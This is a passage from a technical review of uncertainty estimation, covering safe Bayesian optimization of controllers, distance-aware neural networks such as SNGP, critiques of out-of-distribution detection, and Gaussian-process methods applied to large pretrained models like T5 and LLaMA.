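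The clearest failure in the review involves an autonomous race car, for which Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) reported safety violations and traced them to wrong GP parameters. Their settings were much like the drone's: a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, short lengthscales, β = 2, and parameters fixed before the run. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause had argued that engineers who can't find the exact parameters can usually choose conservative ones, with short lengthscales and large variances. But whether a lengthscale is short enough depends on how quickly the real function changes, which the engineer doesn't know before the first trial.

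### Two or three standard deviations

Stenger and colleagues find that users set β to a constant in most practical applications. The drone, the race car and the rotational drive all ran with β = 2. Baumann and colleagues (2021) used β = 3 on a Furuta pendulum, which swings from a rotating arm. Stenger and colleagues say that such values often invalidate the theoretical guarantee but may still give useful "cautious" behavior.

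SafeOpt often tries settings on the edge of the safe set, where the lower bound barely meets the threshold. If the GP is exactly right, a trial there has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe with β = 2 and a 0.13 percent chance with β = 3. Thirty such trials would include an average of 0.7 unsafe ones with β = 2 and 0.04 with β = 3. The drone had none in 30 flights with β = 2, perhaps partly because many of its flights were well inside the safe set, where the program was refining the best gains. The short lengthscale may also have made the GP's uncertainty larger than necessary.

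Many of the safe-exploration papers also fix the lengthscale and the other GP parameters before the run. This meets one of the theorem's conditions, but Stenger and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear how to find the right values for a truly unknown function. They say an important next step is to show, outside the laboratory, how to determine both these parameters and β before the first trial.

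An engineer might reasonably use SafeOpt with β = 2 whether or not the theorem's guarantee applies. The usual alternatives are tuning by hand or using an ordinary optimizer that begins by destabilizing the drone. SafeOpt improves on the ordinary optimizer because it starts from a working setting and stays close to what it has already measured. An occasional violation does little harm if the threshold leaves a wide margin before any damage, or if an independent safety system can stop the machine.

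### What a clean record can show

The argument is much weaker where a single failure would be a disaster, because a short record without failures provides little information about rare ones. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent.

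The table gives the limit for several numbers of trials. The last two columns show how long the trials would take at five seconds each, as with the drone's flights excluding the pauses between them, and at three minutes each, which is plausible for the motor.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Time at 5 seconds each | Time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 hours |
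| 100 | 3.0% | 8 minutes | 5 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 minutes | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 hours | 6 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 42 hours | 9 weeks |

Even these limits overstate what the trials show, because they assume independent trials with equal risk. In safe tuning, the program picks each setting based on earlier readings, and all the trials share one machine and usually one set of GP parameters. Without independence, 30 clean trials are still good evidence that not every trial carried a risk of 9.5 percent or more, given what had happened before it. But they are also compatible with 29 trials that carried almost no risk and one that was very dangerous.

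The dangerous trials are likely to be those that enter new territory. If only ten of the drone's 30 flights did so (an invented number), the upper limit for that kind of flight would be 26 percent, even if the flights were independent.

The sample is even smaller for judging whether the same method will be safe on a different machine. In the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, the band with β = 2 tended to fail on a given function either almost every time or almost never. If real machines behave similarly, 30 flights of one drone amount to roughly one observation. If each of the 16 papers had covered a different machine, chosen at random, and reported no violations, the upper limit on the share of machines with a violation would still be 17 percent. In fact, the race car did have violations, and researchers don't choose or publish their trials at random.

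Testing the theorem's guarantee would also take many runs. To confirm with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability per run is at most δ = 0.05, an experimenter would need 59 runs without a failure on the same machine, each starting with an empty GP. At 30 flights per run, that is 1,770 flights, although the drone found its best gains in the first 30.

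## Neural networks built to notice unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier can't choose its inputs the way a program tuning a drone chooses its trials. For example, a chatbot built to answer questions about the weather will eventually get one about a bank account, and it should decline to answer rather than treat it as a weather question.

A GP's standard deviation could warn that an input is unfamiliar, but GPs with standard kernels work poorly on photographs and sentences. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, and a kernel that compares pixels treats them as unrelated. Neural networks avoid this problem by converting the input, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, called the hidden representation, in which simple boundaries separate the classes. Since 2020, several groups have placed a GP or a similar distance-based model on top of that representation. Their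 methods need one pass through one network, whereas the usual alternative, a deep ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions, which multiplies the computation required.

### The best bet when anything can happen

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, used decision theory to justify this design. They score a classifier's probabilities with a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. (Calibration alone is too weak a goal. A classifier that ignores its input and always states each class's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated.) One such rule is the Brier score. If the classifier gives K classes the probabilities p₁ to p_K and class j turns out to be correct,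 the score is

1 − 2pⱼ + Σₖ pₖ²

and lower is better. Inside the training domain, the data show which probabilities are good. Outside it, Liu and colleagues assume nothing, so nature may choose whichever outcome hurts the classifier most, which is the class with the smallest p.

A uniform prediction gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K and scores 1 − 1/K whichever class is correct. Any other prediction has a worse worst-case score, because its smallest probability is below 1/K and the sum of its squared probabilities is above 1/K. With ten classes, the uniform prediction always scores 0.90. A prediction that gives one class 0.98 and splits the rest equally scores almost 0 if it is right and 1.96 if it is wrong.

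The best worst-case prediction over all inputs is therefore a mixture:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) · P(familiar) + (1/K) · P(unfamiliar)

To use this formula, a model must estimate the probability that an input comes from the training domain. Liu and colleagues infer that the model must therefore measure how far the input lies from its training data. They call this ability distance awareness and describe it as a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates.

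### Testing the step from "far" to "uniform"

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede in a footnote to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the longer version of their work, that the uniform prediction is conservative. This prediction is based on the assumptions that nature is an adversary and that the classes have nothing in common, as when a patient has a different cancer that needs a completely different treatment. Real shifts are often milder. For example, a pickup truck is unfamiliar to a network that has only seen other trucks, but "truck" is still a sensible answer.

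Their own experiments show how the assumption can make predictions worse. An ordinary network that classified 95.8 percent of clean test photographs correctly still got 79.0 percent right after the photographs were corrupted with noise, blur and similar effects. If it gave every corrupted photograph a confidence of 0.98, its average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.41. A confidence of 0.79, matching its accuracy, would score 0.37, while the uniform prediction scores 0.90. With ten classes, the overconfident network beats the uniform prediction whenever its accuracy is above 54 percent.

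So distance alone is a poor reason to discard a prediction. The worst-case argument is convincing where no label can be right, as with the bank question, or where a confident mistake would do far more harm than a refusal. It also leaves open how to measure distance and where to set the cutoff. Liu and colleagues assume a suitable distance, such as one based on similarity of meaning for sentences.

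Their formal definition is also flawed because it requires uncertainty to increase with the average distance to the training data. Suppose the training inputs lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. The empty center is at distance 1 from all of them, but a point on the circle is at an average distance of 1.27. A model that satisfied the definition would be more certain at the center, where it has no data, than at the training inputs. A GP with a short lengthscale is more uncertain at the center, because its variance depends mostly on the nearest data. In practice, the method uses the looser idea that uncertainty should grow as an input moves away from the data.

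### How a network loses track of distance

The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes a logit, which is a weighted sum of the hidden representation, and converts it into a probability. The classifier's confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between the classes, and that distance can increase as the input moves away from all the data. Take a two-class network whose logit is 2x, trained on inputs between −2 and 2. Its confidence is 0.98 at x = 2 and rises to about 0.999999998 at x = 10, where it has no data.

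Averaging several such networks doesn't necessarily help, because they can all make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks on toy problems with two-dimensional inputs, such as two interlocking crescents of points, and then tested it on a separate cluster absent from the training data. The ensemble's predictions were uncertain near the boundary between the crescents but confident on the new cluster.

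Replacing the last layer with a GP is not enough on its own to detect unfamiliar inputs. The GP measures distances between hidden representations, and training can give very different inputs nearly the same representation, a problem called feature collapse. Suppose each input has two coordinates and only the first helps to predict the label. The network can ignore the second without doing worse on its training task. If it does, it gives (1, 0) and (1, 50) the same hidden representation, so the GP has the same variance at both, even if all the training data lie near (1, 0).

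To prevent it, Liu and colleagues ask the hidden layers to respect distances in both directions:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two inputs, h(x) is the hidden representation, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit stops the network from giving different inputs the same representation, and the upper limit stops it from exaggerating trivial differences, such as faint noise in a photograph.

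### Keeping distances through the hidden layers

Many modern networks consist of residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose g changes by at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1. When two inputs are a distance d apart, their corrections differ by at most αd, so the layer's outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. After n such layers, the limits are (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times the original distance.

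Spectral normalization controls α. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. At every training step, the program estimates this norm and, if it is above a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down until the norm equals c.

The resulting guarantee is weak for deep networks. Liu and colleagues used twelve residual layers for the toy problems. With α = 0.5, twelve layers can shrink a distance to 0.0002 of its original size or stretch it by a factor of 130. With α = 0.1, the corresponding factors are 0.28 and 3.1, but then the layers can do little more than pass on their input, and accuracy suffers. If c is 1 or more, the proof gives no positive lower limit. The proof also requires the hidden representation to have as many numbers as the input, whereas image networks usually compress their input. Liu and colleagues say that strict preservation is impossible in practice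 and probably undesirable. They tune c on validation data and settle for approximate preservation.

The kind of distance the network preserves also matters. Spectral normalization works with distances between raw inputs, which can differ from distances in meaning. For example, adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes its text but can reverse its meaning. Liu and colleagues prove that limits on raw distance imply some limits on distance in meaning, but these become looser as the two kinds of distance differ more.

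### A Gaussian process as the last layer

The combination of spectral normalization and a GP output layer is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). An exact GP needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. For the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, that is 2.5 billion entries. SNGP replaces the matrix with D random features, 1,024 in the benchmarks:

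φ(x) = √(2v/D) · cos(W h(x) + b)

A setting that Liu and colleagues call the kernel amplitude determines the prior variance v. The program draws the entries of W from a standard normal distribution and those of b uniformly between 0 and 2π, and keeps both fixed during training. For two inputs x and x′, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is then close to v · exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2), the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 applied to their hidden representations. The linear model φ(x)ᵀw therefore approximates the GP, and the network only has to learn the weights w and its hidden layers.

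Class labels aren't normally distributed, so the exact formulas for the GP posterior don't apply. SNGP uses a Laplace approximation. It trains the network in the usual way to find the best weights, then treats the remaining uncertainty about w as a normal distribution around them, which is narrow where a small change in w would fit the data much worse. For two classes, the covariance matrix S of the weights and the variance of the logit are

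S⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ  and  σ²(x) = φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

where pᵢ is the network's probability for training example i. The program adds up the sum during its last pass through the training data.

With direct measurements and a fixed kernel, a GP's variance depends only on where the data are. Here it also depends on how confident the network's predictions are for those data. An example with pᵢ = 0.5 counts 25 times as much as one with pᵢ = 0.99. A hundred identical examples reduce a prior variance of 1 to 0.04 if pᵢ = 0.5, but only to 0.50 if pᵢ = 0.99.

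Karvonen and Oates advise against this kernel because its variance can be too low far from the data. Liu and colleagues chose it for simplicity and note that drawing W from another distribution gives other kernels, including the Matérn.

### From variance to confidence

SNGP combines the logit and its variance into one probability with what Liu and colleagues call a mean-field approximation. For two classes, it is

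probability = sigmoid( logit / √(1 + (π/8) σ²) )

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 0.5. For a logit of 4, the results are:

| Variance of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.65 |

The variance can't rise much above v, which is set by the kernel's amplitude, so the amplitude limits how far the variance can lower the model's confidence. The method Liu and colleagues published in 2020 had no amplitude setting, which fixed v at 1. The variance alone could then lower a confidence of 0.98 only to about 0.97. Far from the data, the logit should also shrink toward 0, as the posterior mean does in any GP with a prior mean of 0, bringing the probability toward 0.5. But the logit shrinks only if the hidden layers have kept the unfamiliar input far from the familiar ones.

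The 2022 version sets the amplitude by minimizing the log loss on a small set of held-out examples from the training distribution. The model's maximum uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on familiar data.

Liu and colleagues found that the amplitude made little difference to detecting unfamiliar inputs. They suggest this is because multiplying every variance by a constant leaves their order unchanged. The variances do keep their order, but the benchmarks rank inputs by probability, and that order can change. For example, an unfamiliar input might have a logit of 4 and the full prior variance v, while a familiar one has a logit of 2 and a tenth of that variance. The unfamiliar input then gets the higher probability when v = 1 (0.97 against 0.88) but the lower one when v = 25 (0.77 against 0.81).

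### What the benchmarks measured

For the image tests, Liu and colleagues trained a standard network, Wide ResNet 28-10, on CIFAR-10. They then mixed in photographs of house numbers (SVHN) or other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) and checked whether the network was less confident about the added images. For text, they trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 kinds, then gave it requests that fit none of them. In a fourth test, they trained a network on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested whether it could recognize sequences from 60 classes discovered later as unfamiliar.

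The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The numbers are averages over ten training runs, and each ensemble has ten networks.

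| Method | Calibration error, corrupted CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, unknown requests | AUROC, unknown bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.150 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| GP layer only | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.969 | 0.672 |
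| Deep ensemble | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.964 | 0.671 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.042 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.973 | 0.687 |

One SNGP did about as well as ten ordinary networks at a fraction of the cost. It was better at spotting house numbers and slightly worse at the harder task of spotting CIFAR-100 objects. The two approaches also combine well. An ensemble of SNGPs had less than half the calibration error of an ordinary ensemble on corrupted photographs. (The combination isn't always better. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the calibration error on clean images was 0.013 for a single SNGP and 0.039 for the ensemble of them.)

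The results for the separate components fit the theory less well. A GP layer without spectral normalization should suffer from feature collapse, and on the crescents it did. On CIFAR-10 it performed as well as the full method, with differences within the variation between training runs. Either feature collapse did little harm in the photograph tests or spectral normalization did little to prevent it. Spectral normalization did help on bacteria and on text, where it raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969.

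The bacteria test is also the most realistic, since Liu and colleagues note that 60 to 80 percent of the sequences in real samples can come from unknown classes. An AUROC of 0.672 means that when a sequence from an unknown class was compared with one from a known class, the network was more confident about the unknown one about a third of the time. House numbers are easier to tell from animals and vehicles, so a high score on them is weak evidence about the inputs a system will meet in use.

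These are results on small networks by today's standards, and GP layers on large pretrained models need separate evidence.

### Knowing when it is wrong

Several other methods combine a constraint on the hidden layers with a measure of distance. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, sorted them into a common scheme:

- **DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a central point for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one as the uncertainty. It penalizes the network during training when its output changes too much or too little with the input.

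- **DUE** (deterministic uncertainty estimation) uses spectral normalization and a GP layer, as SNGP does, but summarizes the training data with a limited number of representative points instead of random features.

- **DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty) also uses spectral normalization, then fits a normal distribution to the hidden representations of each class and flags inputs that are improbable under all of them.

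- **MIR**, by Postels and other colleagues, doesn't constrain distances. It makes the network reconstruct its input from the hidden representation, so the network can't discard too much.

A method can detect unfamiliar inputs well without indicating when its predictions are wrong. For example, a detector could flag house numbers perfectly without using the classifier. Postels and colleagues therefore tested whether each method assigned higher uncertainty to its mistakes than to its correct answers as conditions gradually worsened. They call this calibration, but it is a weaker requirement than the usual one because it depends only on the order of the uncertainties.

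They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They also rendered street scenes in a driving simulator and made them darker or rainier step by step. The baseline measures the ordinary network's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times with random parts switched off. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

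| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

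DUQ scored 0.773 on CIFAR-10 and failed to train on CIFAR-100. Most of the single-pass methods were no better than the ordinary network, and DDU was slightly worse than guessing in the driving scenes. Postels and colleagues conclude that only SNGP consistently beats the ordinary network. Their results support this on the three corrupted data sets, but SNGP was marginally behind the ordinary network in the driving simulator, the most realistic of the four tests.

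They think SNGP did better than the other methods because its uncertainty comes from its predicted probabilities, which take the classes into account. DDU and MIR use only an input's position among the hidden representations, which reflects many things besides whether the prediction is right. For example, an image of a dark street may be far from the training data even where the network labels the road correctly.

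### Does a stronger constraint help?

If these methods work because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should give better uncertainty, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths, then rotated the test digits in steps from 0 to 180 degrees. Only MIR's uncertainty clearly improved as the constraint got stronger (rank correlation 0.96). DUQ's uncertainty tended to get worse as its penalty got stronger (−0.83).

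The result for SNGP is hard to interpret. The correlation was 0.61, but a smaller value of SNGP's setting means a stronger constraint, and it isn't clear whether the correlation's sign accounts for this. The networks were also plain stacks of three hidden layers, and the proof that spectral normalization preserves distances doesn't apply to them unless they had residual connections. The experiment casts doubt on the theory but doesn't refute it.

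Postels and colleagues also found only a weak link between how strong the distance constraints were and how well the networks detected unfamiliar inputs. They suspect the problem is the distance measure, because the straight-line distance between two images' pixel values means little. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, in which spectral normalization gave no improvement over the GP layer alone.

### Earlier layers and last layers

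Spectral normalization must be applied during training, so it can't help with a network that is already trained. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, look for an earlier layer that hasn't collapsed. At each layer, they measure the share of total variation that lies within classes and the accuracy of assigning each input to the class with the nearest average. They choose the layer with the highest accuracy among those where more than a fifth of the variation is within classes. They then compress its output and fit one simple statistical model to flag unfamiliar inputs and another to make predictions.

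On CIFAR-10, this reduced the calibration error of a Wide ResNet from 0.023 to 0.005, while retraining with spectral normalization reduced it only to 0.022. The method also works for networks without residual layers, such as VGG-16, whose AUROC for telling pictures of clothes from handwritten digits rose from 0.93 to 1.00. But an unmodified ResNet-18 scored 0.99 on the same task, so the task is too easy to show much.

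Their test for collapse is also indirect, because it uses only the familiar classes. A layer can preserve a lot of variation among cats, such as color and pose, and still place a mouse in the middle of them. The experiments cover digits, clothes and CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether the choice of layer works for harder inputs.

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They approximate a trained network with a model that is linear in either all the network's weights or only those of the last layer, and treat those weights as uncertain. Both versions are equivalent to GPs. The last-layer version compares inputs only by their final hidden representations, while the full version also uses information from earlier layers and requires far more computation.

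Wilson and colleagues report that the last-layer version performed as well as the full version across regression, classification and language tasks, and often rivaled deep ensembles, although many researchers had expected the full version to give better uncertainty. They also used the marginal likelihood to compare how well the two kernels explain data in the limit where the network's width and the number of examples grow together. For networks with random weights, the full version was better only when there were many more examples than units in a layer, and in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training.

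This result is encouraging for SNGP, which also models uncertainty only in its last layer, but it doesn't show that the last layer is safe from collapse. If two inputs have the same final representation, the last-layer version must give them the same variance. The full version could still give them different variances, yet it did no better overall. Either collapse rarely mattered in those tasks, or using earlier layers through this particular kernel wasn't enough to overcome it.

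### The kernel decides

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) raised a deeper objection in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, arguing that Bayesian inference doesn't by itself make a model uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. They studied infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to GPs and allow exact inference, so approximation error couldn't explain a bad result. For common network designs, the kernels gave uncertainties that didn't reflect where the data were. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly.

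For example, suppose there is one measurement at input 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With the squared-exponential kernel of the earlier example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.80 at input 0 and 0.99 at input 3. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x · x′, it is 0 at input 0 and 0.30 at input 3. Both calculations apply the same formulas correctly, and nobody has measured either input. The linear kernel gives a standard deviation of zero at input 0 because it allows only straight lines through the origin. The last-layer kernel that Wilson and colleagues study has this form, applied to learned features. An unfamiliar input that hardly activates the last layer therefore gets a small variance, though its logits may also be small, which would keep the network's confidence low.

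D'Angelo and Henning also see a conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and generalizing. A model generalizes by making confident predictions about inputs it hasn't seen. A prior that lets it extend a pattern far beyond the data will make it confident there even if the pattern doesn't continue.

SNGP partly addresses this objection by using a kernel whose variance grows with distance, rather than the kernel implied by the network's architecture. But the objection still applies to the hidden layers, because the kernel compares two inputs through k(h(x), h(x′)), and the network learns h from the labels. If h maps a familiar and an unfamiliar input to the same point, the kernel can't distinguish them. Spectral normalization restricts h, but as the twelve-layer example shows, it leaves the network a great deal of freedom. In effect, training the network to separate the known classes determines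 most of the kernel.

### Unsure of the label or unfamiliar with the input

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the goal itself. A classifier learns what distinguishes its classes from each other, which may have nothing to do with what distinguishes them all from everything else. In their example, a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. A blurred photograph of a small dog may leave the network undecided, even though the network was trained on photographs like it.

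They argue that measuring distance between hidden representations doesn't solve this, because the network learned those representations for the same narrow task. An airplane's representation can be close to those of cats, and an unusual cat's can be far from those of other cats. They also argue that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove the mismatch.

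One reply is that SNGP's variance and its label probabilities are separate quantities, so a user can use the variance alone or combine the two differently. Liu and colleagues tried a score that is high when the network has little evidence for any class, as opposed to conflicting evidence for several. It raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.960 to 0.984. This score helps with the blurred dog, where there is evidence for both classes, but not with an airplane that has strong evidence for "cat."

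Another reply is that many users want to know whether the prediction is likely to be wrong and don't need to know whether the input is unfamiliar. An alarm would be a nuisance for a corrupted photograph that the network still classifies correctly. By this standard, label uncertainty is the right thing to measure, and tests by Postels and colleagues show that SNGP measures it somewhat better than an ordinary network on corrupted images. But this reply also fails for the airplane, because every answer the network can give is wrong and it may be confident in one of them.

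To recognize the airplane reliably, a system would need to model what its inputs look like, independently of their labels. Generative models try to do this by estimating how probable each input is. Li, Lu and colleagues find that these models also have fundamental limitations. Postels and colleagues note that invertible networks, which estimate an input's probability directly, can still be fooled by unfamiliar data.

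## Trials on large pretrained models

Developers of language systems usually start with a pretrained model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of text, and adapt it to a task with a much shorter round of training called fine-tuning. Repeating the original training to get better error bars would cost far too much, so researchers have tried adding uncertainty estimates to parts of a finished network, such as its last layer, its internal signals or the few weights that fine-tuning changes.

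### A Gaussian process on top of T5

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) put SNGP's output layer on T5, a pretrained language model, in versions with 77, 250 and 880 million parameters. They combined it with BatchEnsemble, in which the members of an ensemble share most of their weights, so the ensemble uses only slightly more computing resources than one network. They ranked several methods on 54 measures of language performance, covering accuracy, calibration and the detection of requests that a digital assistant doesn't support.

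BatchEnsemble combined with a GP last layer ranked best on average, with BatchEnsemble alone close behind. On two of the three main datasets, both did better than an ordinary deep ensemble, which needs much more compute. On the third, a collection of toxic and harmless comments, Monte Carlo dropout did best. Tran and colleagues also tested vision models with 22 to 325 million parameters. For these models, the best combination replaced the GP with a last layer designed for noisy labels.

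The language version of Plex improved calibration by roughly 3 percent over unmodified T5, on both familiar and shifted data. On average, Plex with 250 million parameters was better calibrated than unmodified T5 with 880 million, so the added components improved calibration more than the extra parameters did.

For detecting unfamiliar classes, however, AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with how well a model predicted held-out pretraining data. Tran and colleagues suggest that good prediction may matter more for this task than good uncertainty estimates. If so, a method can look like a good detector because its inventors used a better model, and comparisons between methods are informative only when they all use the same model.

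### Gaussian processes inside the network

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed activation function, which commonly returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) introduce GAPA (Gaussian process activations), a method that replaces this function with a GP and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

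GAPA runs training text through the network and stores the inputs to a chosen layer's activation function, φ. It then fits a GP to φ at those stored points. The GP's prior mean is φ itself, so the stored values already match the prior and the posterior mean is also φ. The network's predictions therefore don't change. The posterior variance follows the usual GP formula, applied to the vector of inputs for the whole layer. It is near zero at the stored points and grows with distance from them.

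This is an odd use of a GP, because φ is known exactly. Suppose a layer has one unit, with one stored point at 0 and a lengthscale and prior variance of 1. If the unit's total is 3, GAPA outputs the correct value, 3, with a standard deviation σ of 1.00, even though the formula for φ gives 3 without error. So σ measures how far the layer's state is from any state the stored text produced, rather than the unit's likely error.

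Bergna and colleagues set the scale of this measure from simple statistics, using the median distance between training points as the lengthscale. For classifiers and language models, their method does not compare the resulting uncertainty with the network's mistakes.

An exact GP over millions of stored points is impractical, so GAPA groups them into clusters and keeps only the cluster centers, called inducing points. For each new input, it finds the 50 nearest centers and applies the formula only to those. Bergna and colleagues prove that using fewer centers can only raise the variance, which errs on the side of caution. Their proof doesn't cover the clustering, which can lower the variance. For example, with stored points at −1 and 1 and a lengthscale of 1, the standard deviation at 0 is 0.59. If a single center at 0 replaces both points, the standard deviation there falls to almost zero,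 even though the network never produced the value 0.

GAPA then carries the variances forward to the output. A layer that computes weighted sums multiplies each incoming variance by the square of its weight and adds the results. An ordinary activation function multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. These rules treat units as independent, because storing a covariance for every pair would take too much memory. For a unit that subtracts one input from another, each with variance 1, the rules give a variance of 2, even if the difference between the inputs never changes.

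At the output of a language model, every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) has a logit and a variance. GAPA draws 512 random sets of logits for the 512 likeliest tokens, converts each set into probabilities p, and computes

epistemic uncertainty = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where H is the entropy. If every draw gives two tokens a 50 percent chance each, the result is 0, because the draws agree that the choice is open. If half the draws are certain of one token and half of the other, the average probabilities are the same but the result is 0.69. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that such a split is a modeling convention, since the same variation can count as noise under one model and as ignorance under another.

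### What GAPA detected in LLaMA

Bergna and colleagues attached GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. For each layer they tested, they stored about 12 million activations from Wikipedia articles. They then checked whether GAPA's uncertainty was higher on passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, than on Wikipedia passages whose activations they hadn't stored.

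One baseline divided all the model's logits by a single number, which makes every prediction more or less confident. Bergna and colleagues chose that number using the test results, to find the best score such rescaling could reach. GAPA beat this baseline with about 1,000 or more inducing points. It generally worked better at later layers than at earlier ones, though its performance dipped noticeably in the middle of the network.

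The other baseline, a Laplace approximation on the last layer, did no better than chance. Bergna and colleagues found that its estimate of how much the data constrained the weights was close to zero. The posterior is therefore almost the same as the prior, and the variance gives hardly any information about which text was in that data.

The GAPA paper acknowledges that OpenWebText is probably familiar to LLaMA and is new only relative to GAPA's stored activations. The test therefore shows that GAPA can distinguish text from the collection that supplied those activations from other text, but not whether LLaMA makes more mistakes when GAPA's uncertainty is high. The test also lacks a baseline that uses only the distance to the nearest stored activation, which would show whether the GP adds anything.

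Tests on small image networks show the trade-offs more clearly. The table shows results for a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Log loss measures how good the predicted probabilities are on familiar images, and lower is better. VaLLA is an approximation that treats the network's weights as uncertain.

| Method | AUROC, house numbers | Log loss | Test time in seconds |
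|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.924 | 0.252 | 0.9 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.229 | 3.0 |
| GAPA | 0.953 | 0.230 | 3.3 |
| VaLLA | 0.960 | 0.188 | 364 |

GAPA's detection was almost as good as VaLLA's and took about a hundredth of the time, but its probabilities were clearly worse. On handwritten digits, the simpler version of GAPA raised the calibration error from 0.005 to 0.016. Bergna and colleagues consider GAPA's main limitation to be the memory it needs to store activations.

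### Uncertainty about what fine-tuning taught

Another option is to model uncertainty only in the weights that fine-tuning changes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

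*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies a Laplace approximation to the low-rank adaptation weights at every layer. The only earlier language models its authors knew of that had used the approximation were 100 times smaller. The paper argues that Bayesian methods have little obvious benefit in pretraining, because data are plentiful and pretrained models seem reasonably calibrated, but that fine-tuned models are often poorly calibrated.

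*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods on multimodal models, gives the formulas for this approach, known as Laplace-LoRA. The covariance of the correction's weights and the covariance of the logits are

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹  and  Λ = J Σ Jᵀ

where F measures how sharply the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens when the weights change, λ sets the strength of the prior, and J says how much each logit moves when each weight does. This is approximately a GP. Wilson and colleagues note that a network approximated this way has a kernel proportional to J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, so two inputs are similar if the same small changes in the weights would affect both answers in the same way.

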